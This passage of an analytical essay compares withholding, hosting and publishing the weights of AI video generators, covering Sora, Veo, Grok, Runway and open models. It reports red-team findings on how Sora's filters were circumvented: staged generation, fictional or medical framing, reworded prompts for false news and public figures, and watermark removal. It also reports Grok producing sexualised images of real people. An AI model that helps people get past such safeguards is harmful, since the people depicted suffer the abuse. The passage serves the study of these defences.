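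Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* reports that the model still appeared to skew its output when testers looked for unfair bias. Google had fixed specific problems with harmful content before launch and said it was still developing new tests and safeguards. It therefore released Veo 3 while bias, the problem it had named just before refusing to release Imagen Video, was still present to some degree. "Mitigated" can mean reduced rather than removed, so Google could argue that it had met its condition.

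It is unclear whether Google ever publicly made that argument. When Google DeepMind (2026) later published a model card for Veo 3.1 Lite, it referred readers to the Veo 3 card for known limitations and reported seeing no safety regression. The absence of a regression from an earlier product does not show that the earlier product had resolved the concerns of 2022.

The wait may have worked as its supporters hoped, since Google released Veo with more safeguards than it had described for Imagen Video. Google may also have accepted more risk once its rivals were releasing video generators. The public record fits both explanations. Google offered Veo as a hosted service and kept the weights private, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they began to offer tools for generating talking faces and copying voices.

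## The case for offering video generation only as a hosted service with safeguards

Supporters of hosted access share many of the worries that led Google to withhold its 2022 models, but they disagree with Google about how a developer should learn which dangers matter. They argue that supervised use reveals habits, mistakes and abuses that laboratory testing misses. The developer can watch what people try, fix the safeguards and widen access gradually. It keeps the weights private so that it can continue doing this after launch.

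OpenAI made this argument for its video generator Sora. In its launch announcement, *Sora is here* (2024), the company wrote that it was releasing the technology to "give society time to explore its possibilities" and to develop norms and safeguards with the public. Google's teams had wanted to reduce the dangers before release, whereas OpenAI expected release to help reduce them.

### From Sora's announcement to its launch

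OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 and opened it to paying customers on 9 December. In between, it gave access to more than 300 people from over 60 countries, including artists and film-makers, and studied the more than 500,000 requests they made. Artists said the visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without it, although the files still carried signed metadata. The company also concluded that artists would need more freedom with some sensitive subjects than it would allow in ChatGPT.

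A laboratory test would probably not have revealed either lesson, but both led OpenAI to loosen its rules. During a trial like this, a developer hears from its users but seldom from the people who might later appear in a fake video, so it may learn more about the drawbacks of safeguards than about the harm they prevent.

OpenAI relied on red-teamers in nine countries to look for abuse, and they examined more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024. They found that medical, science-fiction and fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content, and OpenAI added further protections. The testers also learned to work in stages, uploading the most worrying result that the filters had allowed as the starting point for another video until they reached forbidden material that no single prompt could produce. A filter that judges each request separately can miss this,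 but a hosted service can also look for suspicious patterns across a user's requests.

Sam Gregory (2024), who heads the human rights organisation WITNESS, argued in *OpenAI's Sora Is Here. There Is Still Time To Prepare* that this testing was too narrow because OpenAI had concentrated on plainly forbidden content and paid less attention to innocent-looking footage that misleads people about what happened. WITNESS had warned OpenAI that viewers tend to trust shaky, handheld video, but OpenAI had not invited the organisation to join the red-teaming. Gregory also pointed out that private individuals are not prominent enough for a developer to include on a list of protected people.

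At launch, OpenAI offered Sora only to adults and left out Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Only a small pilot group could upload pictures of people. The company planned to extend access to more users as it improved its protections against deepfakes.

### Sora 2 and the rules on real people

OpenAI released Sora 2, which also generated sound, on 30 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company began with a limited number of invitations. This time it admitted teenagers, with stricter filters, but tightened other rules. Users could not upload videos, upload photographs that showed a realistic person, or ask for public figures by name or description. Real people could appear only through the cameo feature, which let them supply their own likeness and choose who could use it.

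By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed the rule on photographs. According to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could animate pictures of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI filtered these videos more strictly than cameos, and more strictly still if the picture included a child. It also watermarked every such video that a user shared.

This declaration is a much weaker check than cameo, because the person who wants the video gives the assurance and the person in the photograph may never hear about it. For copied voices, OpenAI required a recording of the speaker giving consent. The company closed Sora on 26 April 2026, about a month after describing the new rule, so there was little time to see how often people lied.

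In the same post, OpenAI said its policies for Sora were stricter than those for image generation because video was more realistic and added motion and sound. This is one of the clearest statements from any developer that it treated video more strictly because of the medium itself. However, OpenAI made this distinction in the rules of the service, and it offered both its video and image generators as hosted services.

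### How the safeguards work

Before training Sora, OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material from the training data, which makes it harder for the model to learn to produce such material. This filtering affects the model's weights, whereas the other main safeguards run alongside the model on OpenAI's computers.

When a user sends a request, classifiers examine the text and any uploaded picture, and the service checks the text against lists of blocked terms. For the first Sora, a language model also rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures. Sora also checked uploads against a database of known child sexual abuse material, rejected any match and reported it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

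If the request passes, the model makes the video and more classifiers check it before the user sees it. Sora 2's output checks covered video frames, written descriptions of the scene and transcripts of the speech. OpenAI also trained a separate model to reason about whether the output broke its policies. Sound is harder to check because a transcript doesn't show whose voice is speaking. OpenAI acknowledged that perfect protection for audio was difficult.

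Provenance marks are meant to show where a video came from after it leaves the service. OpenAI added signed metadata to Sora videos and a moving watermark to many of them. It also kept search tools that could trace a video or its sound back to Sora, but only its staff could use them. Users could report videos, human reviewers examined patterns of misuse, and the company could remove videos and penalise accounts.

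Video generation is slow enough to leave time for these checks. A chatbot usually shows its answer while it is still writing, so a long check would make the user wait. Sora took at least several seconds to make a clip, and while the user waited, OpenAI ran a slower, more precise check with a customised version of GPT.

A hosted service loses this advantage when it streams video live, because the user sees each moment before anyone can check the finished clip. The video company Runway plans to release models that show a video while they are generating it, and *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes Runway's solution. The service checks the prompt quickly, starts the stream and sends frames to a classifier that takes less than half a second on average. If the classifier finds forbidden content, the service stops the stream. Runway also checks the whole video for temporal risks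 before the user can download or share it.

In Runway's tests, the prompt check blocked most of the worst material, but borderline prompts sometimes produced brief nudity before the stream stopped. This is a small failure if only the user who requested the video sees it, but it matters more if the video shows a real person, since the user could record the screen and keep what Runway's final check would have blocked.

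Runway's fast classifier is an adapted version of Google's Gemma, so a company can use an open text model to protect a closed video model.

### Two worked examples

OpenAI wanted Sora's filter to reject photographs of real children but allow non-sexual cartoons and drawings of children. A developer building such a filter has to choose between letting some photographs through and blocking some acceptable drawings. OpenAI tested a classifier on 4,974 images.

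| Type of image | Number tested | Flagged as a realistic child | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 missed |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 36 wrongly flagged |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 323 wrongly flagged |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 7 wrongly flagged |

The classifier caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children, or 97.86%. This figure is its recall. Its precision is the share of flagged images that really did show a realistic child:

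1,555 / (1,555 + 36 + 323 + 7) = 1,555 / 1,921 = 80.95%

Nearly nine in ten of the false alarms were pictures of fictitious children, and the classifier wrongly flagged almost a third of the pictures in that group. OpenAI had good reason to accept these errors, because a false alarm stops someone from animating a drawing, while a miss could let someone animate a photograph of a real child. The company also warned that models of this kind can underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, so adults from those groups may be wrongly refused more often.

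The classifier missed 34 of 1,589 children, or about 2%. At that rate, if people uploaded 100,000 photographs of children, it would let through about 2,100. Other filters would still look for sexual content, so most of these would not lead to the worst kind of abuse, but each time the service would have failed to enforce its rule against animating children.

The other example is how many frames a filter checks. Sora's child-safety filters checked two frames per second, or 40 frames in a 20-second clip. At 24 frames per second, a common rate for video, that clip contains 480 frames, so the filters would check one in 12.

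This is less careless than it sounds, because neighbouring frames usually look alike. A forbidden scene that lasts three seconds would appear in about six of the frames checked. Brief images are the problem. If something appears at a random moment for *d* seconds, where *d* is less than half a second, the chance that the filter examines a frame containing it is

*d* / 0.5

Sora's child-safety filters checked two frames per second, so an image that appears for a quarter of a second has a 50% chance of going unchecked. The filter for deceptive election content checked only one frame per second, which would raise that chance to 75%. OpenAI could check every frame, but this would take 12 times as many checks as the child-safety filters made.

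### What Sora 2's test results imply

OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards with thousands of prompts that its red-teamers had designed to defeat them. It gave the prompts to a version of the model that did not refuse requests and graded the resulting videos. It then measured how many unsafe videos the output checks blocked and how many acceptable ones they let through.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Acceptable videos allowed |
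|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content or nudity showing a real adult's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content or nudity showing no real adult | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violent or gory scenes | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The checks blocked 96.04% of unsafe sexual videos that didn't use anyone's likeness, so they missed about one in 25. The share of all Sora videos containing such material would be lower, because most people never ask for it. The number that got through would depend on how many people tried to make them.

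For example, suppose a million people each made ten videos, and one request in a thousand was an attempt to get forbidden sexual content. That would be 10,000 attempts. If they were as hard to catch as the test prompts, about 396 would get past the output checks. If one request in a hundred was such an attempt, about 3,960 would. Checks that catch a high percentage of attempts can therefore still let through many harmful videos on a popular service. The row for real people's likenesses, where the checks missed 1.6%, is more relevant to the victims.

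These estimates leave out the prompt filters, which would stop some attempts before the model generated a video. If prompt filters stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently of the output checks, the 396 videos would fall to about 40. But the two layers may fail on the same requests. When OpenAI tested the first Sora on roughly 200 samples of nudity and suggestive content, the prompt checks blocked 97.25%, and adding the output checks raised this only to 97.59%, a difference of about one sample. The test was small, but it gives no reason to assume that a second layer catches most of what the first misses.

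Persistence also helps an attacker. Someone with a 3.96% chance of success on each attempt would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts:

1 − 0.9604²⁰ ≈ 0.55

If a user gets past the safeguards a few times, the developer of a hosted service can notice and suspend the account. Suspending accounts may therefore protect people more than making the safeguards another percentage point more accurate, provided the developer acts quickly and the user cannot easily open a new account.

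The safeguards also restrict honest users. The output checks blocked 5.4% of acceptable videos in the self-harm category, which could include films about recovery.

### Outside tests of Sora 2

OpenAI's table has no row for false news. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, soon tested this gap. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, they asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online, and tried up to two other wordings when it refused. Sora produced videos for 16 of the claims, including 11 on the first attempt. One video showed an election official in Moldova destroying ballots, and most of the others looked like news broadcasts.

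The test showed that a person without technical skill could use Sora to make videos of false claims in minutes. It used only 20 claims, all chosen because they were false, so it does not measure how often people used Sora to deceive. OpenAI replied that the videos appeared to break its policies and that it took action when it detected misuse.

A filter can't easily do better here, because the same clip can be fiction or a lie depending on the caption. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2024, giving the example of a protest scene that someone could later present as real. It thought preventing every misuse of this kind was neither practical nor advisable, and it relied on provenance marks so that viewers could identify AI-generated video.

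Those marks proved weak. Rubinson and Chomnalez removed Sora's watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool, which left only a slight blur. They also found three Sora videos of police supposedly detaining and pepper-spraying protesters that had drawn millions of views, and many viewers seemed to believe them even though the watermark was still there. Asking a chatbot whether a video is AI-generated is not a good substitute. The Decoder reports that in a later NewsGuard test, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92.5% of Sora videos as AI-generated, although OpenAI makes both products.

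Other people got past OpenAI's filters for specific kinds of content. *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, describes researchers who generated scenes of mass shootings and bomb scares despite the rules on violence, and users who shared prompts for avoiding the limits on sexual content.

One of NewsGuard's results supports hosted access. On 10 October, Sora blocked prompts that named Volodymyr Zelensky but produced a lookalike when asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". By 15 October, the same prompt no longer worked on any of the several accounts NewsGuard tried. OpenAI did not explain the change, but the company most likely fixed the problem. If so, it did so within five days and for every user at once.

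### Grok and the need for a willing supervisor

A hosted service is only as safe as its developer chooses to make it. The most damaging example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which had an account on the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. At the end of December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children. Grok edited still images rather than video, but xAI had the same kind of control over it that OpenAI had over Sora.

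Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand.

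The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a wider definition that included men and children and counted people in swimwear. It classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised and scaled this up to about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group classified every image correctly.

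Neither estimate gives the exact number of images that showed real people who had not consented. But Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

Hosting probably made this abuse worse, because users did not need a powerful computer, a download or any skill, and X supplied the photographs and the audience. A model running only on private machines would not have posted its output under the victim's photograph.

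X first put the responsibility on users, with its safety account warning at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January xAI announced that it had blocked that account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block also applied to paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

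The sharp fall shows how much power a hosted developer has. xAI could have imposed the new limits at any time in the previous week. Conger and colleagues also found that the limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

Nine reporters then tested the new curbs for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They asked Grok for sexualised images, in many cases warning that the person shown did not consent. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. Hosted systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. The refusals show that safeguards against these requests were available, so xAI's failure was mostly a matter of effort or intention.

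Suzanne Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) cites reports of internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. X had also published three annual assessments of the risks on its platform, as European law requires, without mentioning Grok in any of them. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit material, and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* described dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website.

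DALL-E 2, an earlier image generator that OpenAI launched as a hosted service in April 2022, had a much better record than Grok. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had removed sexual material from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, filtered the output and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used it to make intimate images of particular people on a large scale. Safeguards may not explain the whole difference, because DALL-E 2 was also a weaker tool than Grok, which could edit any photograph on X at a user's request.

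Supporters of hosted access therefore need some way to make a careless developer use the control it has. Public anger led xAI to act within about two weeks, but only partly. Courts and regulators have been slower. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The European Commission had not decided its case against X by early December.

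From 2 December 2026, companies may not offer an AI system in the European Union unless it has adequate technical safeguards against generating non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Vergnolle doubts that a new rule will achieve much if regulators do not enforce the ones they already have.

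## The case for publishing the weights of video models

Supporters of open weights want people to be able to use a model without relying on a host such as xAI. Most of their reasons concern research, cost and competition rather than abuse. Three early open video generators came out in late 2024: Genmo's Mochi 1, Lightricks' LTX-Video and Tencent's HunyuanVideo. NVIDIA followed with Cosmos, a family of models for robotics and simulation, and the Beijing start-up Sand.ai released its MAGI models.

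### Arguments that apply to any kind of model

Yaron Inger, chief technology officer of Lightricks, argues in Techzine's *Why it’s important for AI companies to open source their models* that outsiders who can change a model will find uses its developer would never have imagined, and that start-ups can build products on it without prohibitive costs. Businesses can also run it on their own computers and keep their data private. Inger expects developers to take more care over safety and bias when they know that outsiders will inspect the model. None of these arguments is specific to video, and Inger's main example of a successful open release is Llama, a text model.

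Inger's claim that third parties have verified the data behind open models goes too far, because a developer can publish weights without publishing any data. Tencent did not disclose the datasets it used for HunyuanVideo, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*. With the weights alone, researchers can measure a model's biases, study its internal workings and test how easily people can remove its safeguards, but they cannot reliably find out which videos it was trained on.

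Sand.ai's reason is more commercial. According to ITBear's *Sand.ai开源4800亿参数视频模型MAGI-2* (2026), the company thinks a young AI company gains most when many people see, try and build on its work. A student in northern Europe contacted Sand.ai after seeing its first open model and later took charge of one of its products. An NVIDIA engineer asked to use a Sand.ai programming tool in NVIDIA's training software, and the tool was added in June 2026. The NVIDIA example supports publishing code more than publishing weights.

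The 2024 Interconnects newsletter article *Text-to-video AI models are already abundant, but the products?* predicted that a start-up would release video weights for this sort of reason. Companies were already preparing much better second-generation models, so they would lose little by giving away the first generation and would attract customers. Mochi 1 and LTX-Video appeared within months. However, the prediction was based on the risk to the company and left out the risk to people who might appear in the videos.

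Supporters also want to stop a few hosts from controlling the technology. fxguide's *The power of on-premises open-weight models for generative media* describes an open letter whose 35 signatories included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights widen access, encourage competition and improve security because many people can test the models. NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it sells the processors people would use to run the models.

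The video market shows some evidence of competition. The Chinese company MiniMax launched the video generator H3 on 31 July 2026 and published its weights. The hosting company fal then trained its own version, H3 Max. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* also lists Pika's H3 Flex, which appears from its name to build on H3 too. In November Pika charged $2.10 for a minute of video and MiniMax charged $4.80. Most customers still depend on a host, but they have more hosts to choose from.

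### Why film studios and robotics researchers want the weights

Film studios have reasons to run a video model themselves. JD Vandenberg, a consultant who previously worked at Disney and Netflix, explains in fxguide that a hosted model can change without warning, so the same request no longer gives the same result, and that it can also be withdrawn. The film project Critterz missed its planned debut at Cannes after OpenAI closed Sora, and its producers had to find another AI supplier. A studio with its own copy of the weights can keep one version for a whole production and run it on computers with no outside connection, which protects unreleased footage. It can also connect the model to its editing software and save files at a higher quality than most hosted tools provide.

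Video costs are hard to predict because film-makers throw away most of what they generate. A member of the team behind *Air Head*, a short film made with Sora in 2024, estimated that it took about 300 seconds of generated video to get one second of finished film. Vandenberg points out that the team's figures don't quite agree and calculates a more cautious ratio of at least 80 to 1. In August 2026, hosted services charged between about $0.05 and $0.75 per second. The cost of one finished minute would therefore lie between

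80 × 60 × $0.05 = $240

and

300 × 60 × $0.75 = $13,500

The higher figure is roughly the price of a professional graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, which the studio could keep using. The comparison leaves out electricity and skilled staff, so a studio that needs only a few clips would probably do better paying a host. Private use also brings a security problem. fxguide warns that attackers can hide malicious code in the tools people use to run open models, and that most studios cannot check all the code in those tools.

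Companies that handle confidential documents have similar reasons to run text models privately, but repeated takes, large files and long productions make the benefits greater for video models. Studios need the weights for this, but a developer could license them privately to companies it knows instead of publishing them. Each extra copy would still raise the chance of a leak.

Academic researchers depend more on published weights. For a video of a few seconds, a model has to process hundreds of thousands of tokens, or even over a million, according to 智东西's *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路* (2026). A 1,000-word English text needs little more than 1,000 tokens. DeepLearning.AI suggests that the computation required may have slowed research on video, and that open models let researchers experiment without first training a model from scratch.

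One reason to publish weights, their use in robotics, applies almost only to video models. A robot could plan better if a model predicted what its cameras would see after each movement, and generated scenes could supply training examples that would be slow or dangerous to film. Commercial video services take text, pictures and sound as input, but a robotics laboratory may also want to feed in the robot's movements and retrain the model on footage from its own cameras. It can do this freely only if it has the weights. NVIDIA offers Cosmos for this kind of work.

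General video models are not yet good at generating robot training footage. *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅, reports that H3 and Seedance 2.5, a closed model from ByteDance, both failed a test of producing such footage from several camera angles, although both did well on film scenes. The test did not show whether retraining would solve the problem, but it gives researchers a reason to want models they can alter.

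### Whether Sand.ai has opened MAGI-2

Sand.ai published the weights of MAGI-1, whose largest version had 24 billion parameters, in April 2025. In August 2026 it published MAGI-2 Preview, which has 114 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion at a time. On 24 November it announced the full MAGI-2, which has 480 billion parameters, uses about 28 billion at a time, and makes clips of up to 30 seconds with sound.

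Sand.ai has promised to open the full model but does not appear to have done so. In its announcement, *MAGI-2* (2026), the company promised open-source releases "soon" but gave no date. The next day, *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2视频生成模型* (魏 and 鲁, 2026) reported that the company would open the weights as soon as possible. ITBear's headline describes the model as already open, but the article itself describes the release as planned. By early December there was no public sign of the full weights, and customers could use MAGI-2 only as a hosted service.

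If Sand.ai keeps its promise, few individuals will be able to run the model. At two bytes for each parameter, the weights take up

480 billion × 2 bytes = 960 gigabytes

which would fill the memory of 12 NVIDIA H100 processors. The Preview is smaller, at about 307 gigabytes, but ComfyUI Wiki's *MAGI-2 Preview* (2026) reports that its standard software still requires eight specialised processors.

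Outside programmers can reduce these hardware requirements. ITBear reports that developers without the recommended equipment got the Preview working on four NVIDIA L20X processors and published their method. Their version took 9 minutes and 24 seconds to make a ten-second clip, at a lower resolution than the official version. ITBear still expects most customers to find Sand.ai's own service cheaper and easier, at 0.5 yuan per second of high-definition video. The weights would mainly benefit researchers and companies that already have powerful computers.

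### What a licence can limit

Licences for open video models vary widely. The table combines DeepLearning.AI's account of HunyuanVideo, the licence label on *MAGI-2 Preview*, and the summary of H3 and LTX in Pinggy's *AI video generation*. The Pinggy source is a software company's blog post and is less reliable than the licences themselves.

| Model | Reported limits on free use |
|---|---|
| MAGI-2 Preview | Apache 2.0, which sets no limit on country or company size |
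| LTX | Free only for companies with revenue under $10 million |
| HunyuanVideo | Fewer than 100 million monthly users, and not in the EU, the UK or South Korea |
| MiniMax H3 | Not in the US, the EU, the UK or South Korea |

Under the reported terms for HunyuanVideo, a Brazilian app with 5 million monthly users could use the model, but an American social network with 200 million, or a studio of any size in Paris, would need separate permission from Tencent. The cap on users stops Tencent's largest competitors from taking its work for free. Tencent may have excluded some countries out of caution about local laws, but DeepLearning.AI does not give the company's reason.

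Once someone has the files, no technical barrier enforces these limits. The model runs in Paris just as it does in São Paulo, and it works the same however many customers its operator has. Tencent could sue a person who broke the terms or ask a website to remove a copy, but it would first have to find out. That is fairly easy when the user is a large company with a public product, so the user cap is probably the easiest limit to enforce. Reputable studios also have good reason to follow the terms. Vandenberg warns them that they cannot deliver work made with a model whose licence forbids commercial use.

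A licence does much less to stop someone who secretly makes sexual videos of a colleague. Tencent is unlikely to find out, and that person may already be ignoring the criminal law. Territorial limits can therefore shut out honest businesses while barely affecting abusers. American film studios have some of the best reasons to run a model privately, but if Pinggy's summary of H3 is right, they cannot use H3 in the United States without MiniMax's permission.

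### How open and closed models compared in late 2026

The case for open weights is stronger if open models are good enough to replace closed ones. HunyuanVideo, an open model, seemed close to that in 2024. In a test described by DeepLearning.AI, 60 people judged videos made from 1,533 prompts. They preferred HunyuanVideo overall to commercial models from Runway and Luma, although they thought Runway's pictures looked better.

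Closed models then moved well ahead. On 6 March 2026, they held the top 12 places in a ranking of text-to-video models by Arena (2026), a site where visitors vote on AI output.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows people two videos made from the same input and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that chess players also use. On the usual Elo scale, if one model leads another by *d* points, its expected share of the votes between them is

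1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The table uses three Artificial Analysis rankings: the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from June 2026, the *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from August, and *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* from 26 October. Scores are not comparable across rankings.

| Date | Task, with sound | Best open model | A leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Text to video | LTX-2.3 Fast, 976 | Seedance 2.0, 1,211 |
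| August 2026 | Image to video | MiniMax H3, 1,184 | Seedance 2.0, 1,191 |
| October 2026 | Image to video | MiniMax H3, 1,140 | Seedance 2.5, 1,138 |

The 235-point lead in June meant people would prefer the closed model about 79% of the time. By October the difference was two points, far less than the margin of error of about 16 points on each score. For silent clips made from an image, H3 scored 1,356 and the leading model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash, scored 1,368. NVIDIA's best Cosmos model was further behind, at 1,275.

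This near-equality depended heavily on H3. In the November ranking of open text-to-video models with sound, H3 scored 1,159 and Pika's H3 Flex 1,124, while LTX-2.5, the best model from Lightricks, scored 939. People would choose H3 over LTX-2.5 about 78% of the time. A business that cannot legally use H3 would notice a large gap unless another open model suited it. One possibility is MAGI-2 Preview, which has a permissive licence and was sixth in the August ranking.

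The full MAGI-2 could become a second leading open model if Sand.ai publishes its weights. Faisal (2026), in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*, reports that it tied for first place in Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking, while 杨 (2026), in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*, puts it second. Until the weights are published, either ranking counts as a result for closed models.

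H3 also had a clear lead in the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, but this benchmark counts refusals as failures, which can make a model with fewer safeguards look more capable. In the 23 October update, H3 scored 71.46 for turning images into video, compared with 67.38 for Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and 64.63 for ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. The technology site 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) notes that the Google and ByteDance models scored zero on tasks that their services blocked, for example because of limits on showing real people.

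### The objection from sexual abuse

Developers can easily foresee that some people will use an open video model to make sexual videos of people they know. MAGI-2 Preview can animate a still image, and when someone runs it privately, no host can stop them from using a photograph of a classmate or former partner. Journalists reported the sexual use of Alibaba's Wan 2.1 soon after its release in February 2025, so companies that published video weights later had clear warning.

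Public arguments for open video weights have mostly not addressed this problem. Inger's essay in Techzine does not mention sexual abuse, and its closest answer is that public scrutiny makes developers work harder on safety and ethical training. The open letter that NVIDIA signed acknowledges risks but similarly argues that transparency improves safety. Scrutiny can help with faults such as bias, which most users would want fixed, but it helps much less when the user wants the harmful result and can retrain the model to produce it.

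Developers could also remove sexual material from the training data before publishing, or release a version that cannot make a video from a photograph. Outsiders might undo either measure, as they did with Chameleon.

A developer could also give the weights only to studios and robotics laboratories it has vetted. This would preserve many of the benefits specific to video, including private production and models that researchers can alter. It would lose most of the open inspection and unplanned invention that Inger values, and Sand.ai would reach fewer of the strangers it hopes to attract. A supporter of full publication has to weigh these lost benefits, which apply just as much to text models, against the abuse.

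## The case that cost, copyright and legal exposure decide more than safety does

Sceptics think that cost, competition and the fear of lawsuits influence the release of video models more than safety does, whereas people who favour withholding, hosting or publishing the models all treat the decision as a judgement about benefits and dangers. The sceptics also think companies talk about safety because it sounds better. Outsiders can rarely prove this, since companies seldom publish their private reasons. But if the sceptics are right, a company would change its release decisions when its costs or legal risks change, even if the model is no more or less dangerous.

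### The closure of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, less than six months after releasing Sora 2. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the programming interface that let other companies use Sora in their own products.

OpenAI attributed Sora's closure to a shortage of computing power. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) said that the company was closing Sora "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that its researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said "It's always about compute" in a podcast interview reported in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He compared the decision to one OpenAI made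 at the time of GPT-3, when it dropped several projects that were working well so that it could concentrate on language models.

Jin and Toonkel (2026) gave a fuller account in the Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*. OpenAI was weeks from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed processors for the coding and business products that would use it. It had fallen behind Anthropic in those products and was preparing to go public. The Sora team was about to train another video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI calculated the cost and cancelled the training. The company had first planned to keep selling video generation through ChatGPT, then decided to drop it altogether.

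Sora was also losing users. Jin and Toonkel cite figures from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that the app peaked at about a million users soon after launch and had fewer than 500,000 in later months.

In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman why OpenAI had given up on its video generator, Sora, when it was making progress. Brockman said that Sora and the GPT models were different branches of technology, and that OpenAI would struggle to develop both with limited computing power. The company kept image generation because ChatGPT's image generator uses the GPT architecture. An advance in that architecture can improve text, speech and images together, whereas Sora needed separate work.

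OpenAI closed its video generator but continued to invest in image generation, and Brockman's explanation accounts for that difference better than safety concerns do. People can also use an image generator to copy a film character or humiliate a real person, so a company worried mainly about those risks would have had reason to restrict both products.

The closure also ended a December 2025 agreement in which Disney was to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*). OpenAI had begun testing a version of Sora for companies, which Disney expected to use for marketing and special effects as early as that spring. Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement, according to Jin and Toonkel, though Altman said Disney's former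 and current chief executives had received advance notice. Altman also said the two companies were still discussing other ways to work together.

There were legal and reputational reasons to close Sora as well. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and other public figures only after family estates and an actors' union protested. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* noted that closing Sora removed a whole category of copyright and safety risk before OpenAI sold shares. Some employees had also worried about the safety of letting people make AI videos, even with safeguards.

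However, the Disney agreement suggests that copyright was not the main reason. A licence from one of the most litigious owners of film characters would have reduced OpenAI's legal risk and brought in a large investment. OpenAI gave up both, which makes more sense if it badly needed the processors.

OpenAI may still find a use for Sora. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, describes OpenAI's talks with a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers. The start-up's founders include Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora, and the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. Under the proposed deal, the start-up would adapt Sora and sell it as software or a service, and OpenAI would receive shares in the company. In October the two sides had not decided whether the start-up would get the model's weights.

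### How much Sora cost to run

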